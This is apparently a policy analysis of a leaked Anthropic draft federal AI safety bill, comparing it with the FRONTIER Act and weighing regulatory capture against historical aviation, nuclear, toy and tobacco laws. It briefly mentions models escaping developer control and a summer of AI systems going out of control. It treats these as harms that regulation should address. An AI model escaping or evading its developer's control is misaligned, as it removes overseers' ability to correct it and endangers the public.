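### What the draft would have changed

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable, imminent and above California's threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers would have to write a safety framework, publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a Chinese analysis based on press reports.

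The table compares the draft with Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act.

| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, leaked in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government standards; explore licensing | Licensed, for the very large developers | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Paying them | Government money or a pooled fund | Developers pay compliance auditors, whatever the result | Developers may pay, whatever the result |
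| Incident reports by developers | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days |
| Blocking a model | Several options, including temporary orders | Commerce can suspend or limit a model in an emergency | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
| Agency rules | Possible, with safeguards | Required for frameworks and evaluators | No power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
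| State frontier laws | Override only if the federal law is strong | Override | Override, and also stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

The draft did improve on the FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim thinks it better handled company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research, although the FRONTIER Act does require developers to describe their cybersecurity and to report every three months on risks from models they use internally. Anthropic's framework shows that the company wanted to require developers to protect their models against insiders as well as outside hackers, and to run regular mock attacks on their own defenses. A thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards, so a law that only examines releases would miss a serious danger.

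Unlike the state laws, which rely on fines, Anthropic's text also set out a procedure for blocking a model.

### Evaluators who certify themselves

Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the lack of licensing would make auditors compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Suppose one evaluator wants eight weeks, full access to internal test results and $3 million, while another will examine the public version of the model for two weeks and charge $400,000. If both are registered, a developer in a hurry has good reason to choose the second. Under the FRONTIER Act, the second evaluator could not assess a very large developer until Commerce had found its methods adequate, and it could lose its license if it approved a model that later proved unsafe.

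Anthropic knew about this problem. Its framework warned against "evaluator shopping" and said the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Critics were asking for safeguards that the company had suggested itself.

The FRONTIER Act also lets a developer pay its compliance auditor, on the same condition that payment can't depend on the result, so the two texts differ less on payment than they first appear to. Illinois doesn't license the auditors its law requires, so self-certification would not have been weaker than existing state law. But under the draft, no one at the federal level would have had the power to correct the problem. Cimino promised to make it clearer that states could keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. That would help, but the quality of a national safety check would then depend on which states chose to act.

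### Blocking a model through the courts

The most heated argument was about how the government would stop a model. Under the draft, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to make its own detailed case in federal court, separate from anything the evaluator had said. The judge would decide every question afresh, "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, rather than asking only whether the experts' conclusion was reasonable.

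The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it does not require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack that would kill 2,000 people, an expected loss of 100 lives. Blocking the model would cost its developer $300 million. A sensible judge would weigh both, and would already have heard about the possible attack when deciding whether the risk met the threshold. But the omission would let the developer's lawyers argue that Congress had listed what the judge must weigh, and had included the developer's loss but not the lives at risk.

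Cimino answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and that Congress should guard against its abuse. This was a practical worry for Anthropic because in 2026 the Trump administration had sent it an export control directive that led the company to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. Mowshowitz, one of the draft's harshest critics, agrees that the government handled the Fable 5 episode terribly and says it damaged relations with American allies. He too wants a formal procedure that a company can quickly challenge in court.

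Mowshowitz and Cimino disagree about what should happen before the judge rules. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take the model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. Cimino compared the draft's procedure to urgent action on workplace safety or dangerous chemicals. That comparison may help his critics more than him because, as Mowshowitz notes, American workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer.

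Anthropic's framework had included such a compromise, a temporary order that lapses unless a court upholds it. This would protect a developer from a long, arbitrary ban without making the public wait days or weeks for a hearing. Cimino conceded that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used" and said the company wanted to keep discussing it.

Another clause, as Stanciuc describes it, barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. Those two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because an export control order had taken Anthropic's models offline. If the clause covered such orders, the draft would have removed a power the government had just used against the company. Otherwise, the government could have avoided the demanding court procedure by using export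 controls again, and the draft would have given Anthropic little protection.

### The threshold from California

Critics also said the harm threshold was too high. 陈 observes that no publicly disclosed AI safety incident would have reached it. Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the threshold directly from California law. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures.

But Anthropic's draft used the figures to help define when the government could intervene, and it also required the risk to be imminent. California's law uses them to determine what a developer must plan for. Suppose a developer finds that its model could help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but knows of no group that is trying. California's law already requires the developer to assess that danger under its published framework. Under the draft, the developer's lawyers could argue in court that no attack was imminent and that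 the government had intervened too early.

Mowshowitz calls the thresholds a compromise between people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher. He thinks the balance of power has since shifted, partly because of incidents such as one involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Cimino agreed that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". The draft was closer to its rivals in Congress on thresholds than on the other three main criticisms he set out to answer.

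### Overriding state laws and freezing the federal one

The draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by frontier developers. It left alone state laws on child safety and civil rights, and Cimino said it also preserved whistleblower laws and people's ability to sue under state common law. In these respects it resembled the FRONTIER Act, but it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than it is today to get a court order against a frontier model.

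Anthropic's draft would have displaced some stricter state rules. It would have extended the deadline for incident reports in New York and Illinois from 72 hours to 15 days, whereas the FRONTIER Act would keep it at 72 hours.

The draft gave the Commerce Department no authority to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as a safe model. It would also have overridden the state laws, so only a new act of Congress could have made the rules stronger. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that anyone who wants to preempt many state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Hashim found the omission indefensible because Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be fully able to improve itself by the following year.

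Rigid rules do have one advantage for a company that fears arbitrary government, because they leave an agency no power to write unfair rules. Anthropic's framework had instead allowed for the possibility that an agency would write rules, and called for procedural and judicial limits on its discretion.

Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He said Anthropic had argued since 2024 that only a very strong federal standard could justify overriding state safety laws, and that any override should be "scalpel-like". He admitted that the draft's wording was not precise enough and said Anthropic would revise it. But he also defended including preemption on political grounds, saying that some members of Congress won't vote for an AI law that doesn't constrain regulation somewhere. Obernolte's long search for a Democratic partner suggests that Cimino was right about this. Mowshowitz accepted that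 a company may circulate something less than its ideal bill, but replied that this draft was nowhere near the very strong standard that Anthropic had said would justify preemption.

Hashim also objected to the timing. Obernolte and Trahan wrote their bill before a summer of incidents in which AI systems went out of control, and before employees of AI companies began warning publicly of disaster. Hashim argues that by October, Congress was more ready to pass a strong law and several states were close to passing stronger ones. A company that wanted tougher regulation therefore had less reason to offer weaker rules than it had in June.

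Cimino answered that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some of its ideas, such as Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development, were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into law. This explains why the newest ideas were missing, but not why the draft left out licensing and rulemaking, which the June framework had already discussed.

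### Amodei's statement in December

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that Amodei was still calling for federal rules, to a chilly reception outside his company. Six days later he addressed the leaked draft, which he had not read himself. According to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026), he said that some congressional offices had asked for language, that his team had gone beyond its task by producing what looked like a complete bill, and that the wording on preemption was too broad.

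Amodei also promised more than Cimino had. As 凤凰网 reports, he said Anthropic would support mandatory tests and audits, evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to an employee's, a waiting period to slow down AI systems that improve their successors, and rules that can delay or stop the release of a dangerous model. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. The leaked draft would have kept states from going further on several subjects, so this is a real change from its text, even if Amodei regards it as what the company believed all along.

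Amodei's admission that he hadn't read the draft makes it less likely that he personally planned the clauses that critics disliked. It is a weaker defense of the company, because congressional staff received the document from Anthropic's federal affairs team and had every reason to treat it as the company's position. Amodei had worked closely on SB 1047, but he didn't read this federal draft, which would have overridden California's later law, before it went to Congress.

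### Was it an attempt at capture?

A critic must define the public interest before applying Carpenter and Moss's test. Anthropic's framework provides an unusually fair definition, because the company wrote it and can't easily call it biased against the company. By that standard, the draft was too weak to justify the preemption it included.

The evidence about Anthropic's intent varies by clause. Cimino defended the court procedure as a deliberate protection against abuse, so Anthropic meant to limit the government's power to block models. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself after a capricious administration targeted it. He quotes Mowshowitz as saying that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone.

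That motive is self-interested, but not necessarily opposed to the public interest. An administration that can switch off an AI model at will could use that power to punish a critic or reward a rival, which the public also has an interest in preventing. This is a reason to involve a judge, but not to let evaluators certify themselves, since that would do nothing to restrain a vindictive official.

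Anthropic attributes the preemption wording to carelessness. The December statement and the promised revision fit that explanation. So does the gap between the draft and the framework, since a company planning to weaken the law would have been unwise to publish the standard for judging it four months earlier. But Anthropic made both the statement and the promise after the leak, when it had strong reasons to back away from the wording. Emails or earlier drafts could settle the question, but neither is public.

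Capture also requires an effect, and the case for it fails for now because the draft is not law and has not displaced any state rule. The draft could still affect a later bill by changing where negotiations start, which is why Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic offering it as a "template or anchor". If a Senate aide starts from a text under which courts owe the government no deference, a final version with slightly more deference can look like a victory for safety, though it may be weaker than the House bill. Researchers could check for this influence by comparing the Senate bill with the leaked draft. Shared distinctive wording, such as the instruction to weigh harm to the developer, would be stronger evidence than a shared harm threshold, which any office could have copied from California.

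## Which clauses in a safety law protect the companies already in the market?

A safety law can protect incumbents by being too strict or too weak. Licenses and expensive testing duties can keep smaller rivals out, while liability shields, narrow definitions and preemption can let large companies carry on much as before. Critics call both outcomes regulatory capture, but the usual remedy for an overly strict law is to loosen it, which would make an overly weak one worse.

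### Two opposite complaints

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also said the company was mainly responsible for state rules that were damaging start-ups. *Law Proofing the Future* likewise says that large technology companies in general "convert public fears into private moats".

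Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). The DMV is the state office that licenses drivers. Sacks predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese developers faced no such limits. Two months later, Anthropic's leaked federal bill drew the opposite accusation from Hashim, who thought the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns.

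These complaints need different evidence. To show that a company wants strict rules to keep rivals out, a critic should identify a duty the company asked for and show that it costs rivals proportionally more. To show that a company wants weak rules, the critic should look for requests to remove duties the company itself would have had to meet.

The public record on California's SB 53 gives Sacks little support. Legislators first limited the heaviest duties to developers with more than $100 million in revenue, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and later raised the threshold to $500 million. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, says Anthropic supported the exemption and had proposed an early version of it. By then Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so the law's full duties would apply to it. A company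 that wanted to burden start-ups would be unlikely to ask legislators to exempt them.

There is more evidence that other companies wanted SB 53 to be weaker. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped the independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed risk assessments of models in internal use from the public disclosure rules. The opponents included the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, but the list doesn't show which group asked for which change.

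### How a costly rule can help a company that pays for it

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large company cuts prices to drive smaller ones out. Predatory pricing means giving up profit now for an uncertain reward later. Raising rivals' costs can pay immediately, even if no rival closes, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the large company can charge more. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

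Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones that accept the market price. The dominant firm gains if the rule raises the price by more than it raises that firm's average cost. If the dominant firm keeps its output unchanged, the model implies a price rise of

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εs))

ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of making one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity ε measures how sharply customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and εs measures how sharply small firms increase production when it does.

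Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, the elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.5 and the elasticity of small firms' supply (εs) is 1. A rule that costs small firms $4 a unit then raises the price by $2, so the dominant firm profits if its own average cost rises by less than $2. If customers can easily go without the product, so that ε is 2, the price rises by only 80 cents.

Most safety duties on AI developers are fixed costs, so they don't fit this version of the model. A developer writes one framework or hires one evaluator however many customers it has, and the duty hardly changes the cost of serving one more. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. But a fixed cost can still help an incumbent. Salop and Scheffman point out that a large enough rise in average costs makes some small firms leave and discourages others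 from entering. For an AI law, it is therefore better to watch the number of new developers than the price of using an AI model.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company can't easily ask a legislature to hurt its competitors, but it can support a rule that other people want for good reasons. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, named this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported the same laws because the laws shut down their legal competition.

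In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle describes joining a federal office in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He was surprised that companies did not always oppose costly rules and occasionally feared he would remove them. He also concluded that regulators prefer simple, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. A uniform duty can cost a small firm as many dollars as it costs a large one, so small firms have reason to worry about that preference.

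The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers, though it accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. It argues that developers have a motive to seek protection because competition is fierce. The technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. This is good evidence of a motive, but the institute doesn't identify a clause that a large developer requested to burden its rivals.

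Campaigns against regulation can also join sympathetic advocates with companies that stand to profit, as Baptists and bootleggers were joined in support of Sunday bar closures. The start-up founders who opposed SB 1047 were sympathetic allies for Meta and Google, which the veto spared from costly duties. A bootlegger's support doesn't make a law bad, since closing bars on Sundays might reduce drunkenness no matter who profits from it.

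### Licenses

A licensing law, like the one Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023, makes a developer get approval before it releases a model. The wait alone can protect incumbents. If approval takes six months, an established developer can keep selling its current model, but a start-up that spends $5 million a month and has no approved product needs $30 million before it can sell anything. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on approval rules for frontier AI, notes several warnings that such rules could concentrate development in large organizations.

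The safety argument for a license is that some harms are irreversible, and a fine is of little use after someone has released a pathogen. Kahn defends safety rules by pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He concedes that large chains probably find it easier to comply, but argues that the public is better off with food safety rules.

The restaurant comparison is a good answer to people who think any regulation amounts to capture. It is less reassuring about competition in frontier AI, because training a leading model costs vastly more than opening a restaurant. Few companies are potential newcomers, so losing even one to slow licensing would matter.

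### Fixed duties and size thresholds

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) observes that large companies can usually afford compliance more easily because much of the cost is fixed. The table shows a hypothetical requirement that costs each developer it covers $5 million a year, with and without a $500 million revenue threshold like California's.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost with no threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
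|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% of revenue | None |
| $499 million | 1% | None |
| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The threshold removes the burden on the smallest firm but not on the company with $501 million in revenue. That company pays 20 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest firm does, and it may be a more serious challenger than the smallest.

The safety argument for imposing the same duties on every developer is that a dangerous model can do the same damage whoever trains it. A revenue threshold could exempt a well-funded laboratory that has a powerful model and almost no sales. California partly addresses this by requiring developers below the threshold to publish a shorter report on each frontier model and to report critical incidents. It also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company can't avoid the full duties by training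 its model in a small subsidiary.

Comparing compliance costs with revenue can also exaggerate the burden on a start-up funded by investors. A company that has raised $1 billion and is spending $200 million on a training run may hardly notice another $5 million, even if its revenue is only $50 million. Published estimates of what frontier safety laws cost developers are hard to find, so it is difficult to test either Sacks's warnings about start-ups or the companies' assurances. Better cost figures exist for toy safety rules.

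### What the 2008 toy law cost

Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in 2008, after several dozen companies recalled toys contaminated with lead. The act set limits on lead and on chemicals called phthalates, and required independent laboratories to test products for children aged 12 and under. Robert Franklin, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, later estimated the cost for three hypothetical toy makers. His analysis appears in Chao and DiMatteo's *Final Rule* (2011), a set of staff papers on carrying out the testing requirement.

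| | Large maker | Small maker | Small-batch maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different toys | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Units of each toy per year | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Annual revenue | $400 million | $4 million | $40,000 |
| Annual testing costs | $4.67 million | $467,000 | $6,222 |
| Share of revenue | 1.2% | 11.7% | 15.6% |

Franklin assumed that each toy needed four rounds of laboratory tests a year at $1,114 a round, then added the cost of samples and record-keeping. These costs apply to each design, so they hurt small makers, which sell fewer copies of each toy. A large company would lose just as high a share of revenue on a toy that sold only 10,000 copies.

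He assumed a typical profit of 5 per cent of revenue. On that basis, testing would cost about a quarter of the large maker's profit and more than twice the small maker's. The small-batch maker pays only $6,222 because Congress exempted such firms from several tests in August 2011, three years after passing the law. Without that exemption, its bill would have been more than $46,000, which is more than it earned.

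These costs are hypothetical, and Franklin left out a possible saving. A company can test a paint or plastic once and use the result for every toy that contains it. In CPSC's *Section 610 Rule Review of 16 CFR Part 1107*, from 2021, a small maker of wooden toys said this had cut the cost of a round of testing from an expected $1 million to about $50,000. The company had still dropped many low-volume products because of testing costs, not because they were unsafe. Crib suppliers said some small makers of custom cribs had left the market.

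About 2,300 businesses registered for the small-batch relief in 2019, but many other small manufacturers earned too much to qualify. The commission's staff concluded that testing remained a significant burden for many small firms, but that small businesses still made up the vast majority of the toy, doll and game industry. The review relied heavily on a few public comments, which can't show how many people decided never to start a toy company. The evidence suggests that the law made low-volume products harder to sell but did not leave the whole market to large firms.

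### Mattel's own laboratories

The toy law also let a manufacturer test products in its own laboratory if a "firewall" protected the testers from company pressure. Mattel, the largest American toy maker, pushed hard for this provision while Congress was considering the bill, according to Claims Journal (2009). The company spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2008, though not all of it on this clause. In 2009 the commission approved seven Mattel laboratories, the first to get the new status, and issued no press release about the vote.

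Mattel and its subsidiary Fisher-Price recalled more than 2 million toys in 2007. When the commission approved two more of Mattel's laboratories in 2010, Jill Chuckas, who made baby bibs and blankets at home, told the San Mateo Daily Journal that it was "not fair". She said Mattel's laboratories had failed to catch the problems. Mattel blamed outside vendors for the recalls.

There were safety arguments for the exception. Mattel's testers worked close to its production lines, and the company said it tested more than any other toy maker. The commission accepted that in-house testing would protect consumers at least as well as an outside laboratory. By the 2009 report, Mattel had had no further lead recalls. Other manufacturers could apply, and two succeeded in 2010.

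Even so, the exception was useless to a company like Chuckas's, which had no laboratory. Franklin saw the same problem in a related part of the commission's 2011 rule, which let firms with accredited in-house laboratories wait up to three years between outside tests instead of one. He expected larger manufacturers to benefit most and thought smaller competitors might suffer.

Mattel's case combines the two complaints about AI companies. Congress imposed a strict duty on the whole toy industry, and Mattel, one of the largest toy companies, helped secure an exception to the expensive part. An AI law would do something similar if it required outside evaluations but let any developer with a large enough testing team certify itself. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, Mattel's lobbying is good evidence of intent, but nobody has shown that the exception left children less safe.

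### Liability shields and self-written standards

A liability shield limits when injured people can sue, and it is worth most to the companies with the most assets. Suppose a court could award $2 billion after a disaster. A developer worth $10 billion could lose all $2 billion, but one worth $50 million would go bankrupt after losing $50 million. The shield would save the larger company up to 40 times as much.

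Developers can fairly argue that they can't foresee every misuse of a model, and that legal protection might encourage them to test more and publish the results. That protection makes sense only if a company has to do something useful to get it. A rival Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected even a negligent developer as long as it published its safety reports.

A less obvious protection lets a company defend itself in court by showing that it followed its own safety framework. This has a reasonable purpose, because if injured people can use every specific promise against a company, its lawyers will advise it to promise as little as possible. But the defense also rewards a company for writing an undemanding framework. Incumbents may also benefit if courts come to treat their frameworks as normal practice, because a newcomer would then have to justify a different approach, even if it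 were better.

### Preemption, definitions and rulemaking

Preemption can help small companies. If 20 states each pass a law that costs $200,000 a year to follow, a developer would spend $4 million a year complying with all of them. That is 8 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue and 0.04 per cent for one with $10 billion. A single national law would save the smaller company a larger share of its revenue. Preemption protects incumbents when the national law is weaker than the state laws it replaces, which was the objection to Anthropic's federal draft.

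The extreme case is a clause that preempts state laws without replacing them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal alternative, and the Senate voted it down 99 to 1. Amodei says Anthropic opposed it, although the company preferred a uniform federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

Narrow definitions attract less attention. SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the definition covers only a theft "that results in death or bodily injury". If criminals copy a model and nobody has been hurt yet, the developer can argue that it has no critical incident to report. Legislators narrowed the definitions of several types of incident in this way while responding to the bill's opponents. The theft of a frontier model is serious even if nobody has been hurt, though the change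 might spare the state office many minor reports.

A definition can also move a duty from one company to another. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* reports that Google and Microsoft pressed the European Union to regulate the businesses that build on general-purpose models instead of the companies that develop them. Those businesses know best how they are using a model, but many are much smaller than Google, so the change would have shifted the duty from incumbents to firms less able to pay for compliance.

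The last item on the list is the absence of rulemaking authority. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power and instead told the Department of Technology to send them recommendations every year. This keeps the decision with elected representatives and reassures start-ups that an official can't suddenly extend the law to them. It also means that, as under the FRONTIER Act, only legislators can extend the law to a dangerous model that falls below the computing threshold. Proposition 22 was far more rigid, since the legislature could change it only with a seven-eighths vote.

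Rigid rules don't always favor incumbents. California's revenue threshold is fixed at $500 million. With inflation at 3 per cent a year, that would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. Unless the legislature raises the figure, the law's full duties will gradually reach smaller companies.

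## When has industry help made a first safety law better?

The best example is the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the first federal law on civil aviation safety. Airlines and manufacturers wanted licensing and inspection, an industry lawyer wrote much of the text, and flying became safer. The results were more mixed when nuclear companies got a cap on accident liability in 1957, and when the largest American cigarette maker supported a tobacco law in 2009.

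### Aviation, 1926

In the early 1920s an American with a few hundred dollars could buy an old military plane and sell rides in it. Time's *Aeronautics* reports an industry count of 1,200 civilian planes in 1922. Established companies flew half of them and had 12 accidents, which injured seven people. Traveling "gypsy" pilots had 122 accidents, which injured 100. The trade group behind the count had a reason to blame outsiders, and it did not adjust the figures for how far each group flew. But the figures help explain why established companies wanted regulation. Crashes by gypsy pilots could frighten their customers too, and licensing would remove some cheap competitors.

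Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* reports that airlines had no liability insurance and that several aviation bills had already failed. William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer, wrote much of the House bill that succeeded. According to the FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator*, he was general counsel of an airmail company he had helped organize in 1925.

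MacCracken's text was stricter than the Senate's because it covered flights within a single state and included criminal penalties. Congress dropped those penalties and limited federal licensing to interstate and foreign flights, but required everyone who used the federal airways to follow the same traffic rules. Downs credits MacCracken's lobbying with making the final law stronger than its sponsors had envisioned.

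In August 1926 MacCracken became the first official to run the new system, an obvious conflict of interest because he had just come from an airmail company. By the end of the year his office had issued rules requiring licenses for aircraft, pilots and mechanics in interstate commerce. Its inspectors had also approved nine aircraft designs by mid-1927 and 287 by January 1930.

The table combines two years of figures from the Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) because airlines had so few fatal accidents in any one year.

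| | 1927–28 | 1937–38 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines: miles flown per fatal accident | 1.1 million | 13.6 million | About 13 times |
| Private flying: miles flown per fatal accident | 290,000 | 650,000 | About 2 times |
| Army: hours flown per fatal accident | 6,000 | 17,000 | About 3 times |

The law does not account for all of the airlines' improvement. The Army did not need civil licenses, yet its flying also became safer, and its fatal accident rate had already fallen by 71 per cent between 1921 and 1926. Engines and aircraft were getting better everywhere. If airlines had improved only as much as the Army, they would have flown about 3 million miles per fatal accident in 1937–38. The remaining improvement, roughly fourfold, must have other causes, and some of it may only reflect faster airliners, which covered more miles in each hour of flying.

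Licensing, inspection and public spending were all among those causes. The government expanded its lighted airways from 2,041 miles in 1926 to 18,655 in 1933, and added radio beacons and weather stations over the same years. No comparable civil accident rates exist from before the law, so nobody can separate the effect of the rules from that of the spending.

Progress was also uneven. Time's *Science* reports 22 million passenger-miles per passenger death in 1933, only 10 million in 1936, and 22 million again in 1938. The law probably made airline travel safer, but it is uncertain by how much.

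The 1926 act had only a modest effect on competition at first, because it set safety rules but did not decide who could start an airline or what it could charge. A second law added those controls in 1938, according to EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*. *The Effects of Airline Deregulation on Airline Safety* (De Jager, 1993) recounts that airlines had lobbied for economic regulation after a series of crashes in the mid-1930s, claiming that unfair competition endangered the public. The industry was arguing for limits on its own competition on safety grounds, as it had argued for inspections in 1926.

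MacCracken's later career also shows how expertise can serve incumbents. After he left the government in 1929, he represented airlines and chaired meetings on which airlines should get airmail routes. Three large companies got most of the contracts, and smaller operators complained of favoritism. The government canceled all the contracts in 1934, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. But the favoritism came from a separate mail law, and the safety act gave the companies no such privilege.

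### Nuclear power, 1957

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but few wanted to risk bankruptcy over a single accident. The Department of Energy (2021) says Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because companies might otherwise have withdrawn. The act was meant to guarantee money for victims and to encourage the industry by limiting its liability.

Private insurers would then cover only about $65 million, according to *Price-Anderson Act (1957)*. The government agreed to cover further losses up to a total of $560 million per accident, and neither it nor the company had to pay anything beyond that. Utilities took sole responsibility for accidents, so the companies that made reactors and parts owed the public nothing. EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability* notes that the government's coverage cost the industry nothing and that both houses passed the bill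 with little discussion.

Industry representatives had asked for unlimited government cover, while some members of Congress wanted none. James Ramey, the executive director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, later said he had proposed $500 million as a compromise. So the industry got less than it asked for. Companies also proposed their own text after the law took effect. In 1961 a utility, Consumers Power, sent the committee an amendment, which the committee printed in a hearing record.

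There was a good case for the act. Without it, a utility might have gone bankrupt after an accident and left victims with nothing. A guaranteed fund of $560 million was worth more to them than an unlimited claim against a company that couldn't pay.

But victims of a larger accident had no guarantee of full compensation, and the limit did not keep up with prices. By the mid-1970s, according to a memo in the Ford Presidential Library, private insurance had risen to $125 million but the total was still $560 million. The extra insurance had saved the government money without increasing the compensation available to victims.

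Congress has since shifted the cost to the industry. The Congressional Research Service (2025) says that after an accident at any covered reactor, the operators of all 95 would have to contribute up to $165.9 million per reactor. With the $500 million of insurance at the damaged plant, these contributions would total about $16.3 billion, which is now the limit on the industry's liability. Because operators share this cost, each has a financial reason to care whether the others run their reactors safely.

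A cap can still weaken the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would cause $40 billion of damage. The expected damage is $4 million a year, but the industry's expected liability under the cap is $1.63 million. Removing that risk for $2 million a year would be worthwhile for the public, but it would cost the industry more than it saved in liability. The operator would have other reasons to do it, including protecting its reactor.

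Safety therefore depended heavily on the regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for protecting the public from civilian nuclear power until 1975 (Walker 1997), and it also had to promote the industry. Congress abolished the commission in a 1974 law and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. The worst accident at an American commercial reactor, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, caused no immediate deaths. Serious accidents have been too rare to show whether the cap made operators less careful.

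The act did little to favor one nuclear company over another because the same cap applied to all operators. It put companies that made electricity in other ways at a disadvantage, since they had to insure their own risks. Critics have called the cap a subsidy for that reason.

### Tobacco, 2009

The 2009 Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco products for the first time. Congress had passed weaker tobacco laws before, beginning with warning labels in 1965. Philip Morris, an Altria subsidiary that sold about half of American cigarettes, supported the bill. Its nearest rival, R.J. Reynolds, which sold about 28 per cent, opposed it (Washington Examiner, *Altria-vs-R.J. Reynolds fight goes to Senate*, 2009). Philip Morris spent $3.9 million lobbying Congress in just three months, according to an Associated Press figure cited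 in *Philip Morris Spent $3.9 Million to Lobby Congress* (2009).

*Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes the law as a compromise between Philip Morris and health groups, and traces it to a failed legal settlement in 1997. In a 1998 paper explaining part of the company's motive, its lawyers wrote that "reasonable" FDA regulation would let adults continue to accept the inherent risks of smoking, while the government studied those risks and told smokers about them. Glantz and colleagues think the company hoped this would shift legal responsibility away from cigarette makers.

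Rivals complained that the law would freeze the market, and its rules on product review gave them a good argument. A company needs the FDA's permission to introduce a new tobacco product. But the law exempted products already on sale on 15 February 2007, the day the bill's sponsors had introduced an earlier version, according to SourceWatch's *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation*. Marlboro could stay on the shelves without review, while a new cigarette had to pass review even if it was less harmful. The date mattered more after 2016, when the FDA extended its rules to e-cigarettes, because almost none of them had been on sale in early 2007.

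Other clauses limited what the FDA could do later:

- It may reduce nicotine in cigarettes but not to zero, and it may not ban cigarettes altogether.
- Before it sets a product standard, it must consider whether companies can meet the standard and whether it would create a large black market.
- Three of the 12 seats on its scientific advisory committee go to representatives of tobacco companies and growers, who can't vote.
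- States may not set their own product standards, except on fire safety. States had already used that power to require safer cigarettes while the industry blocked federal action.

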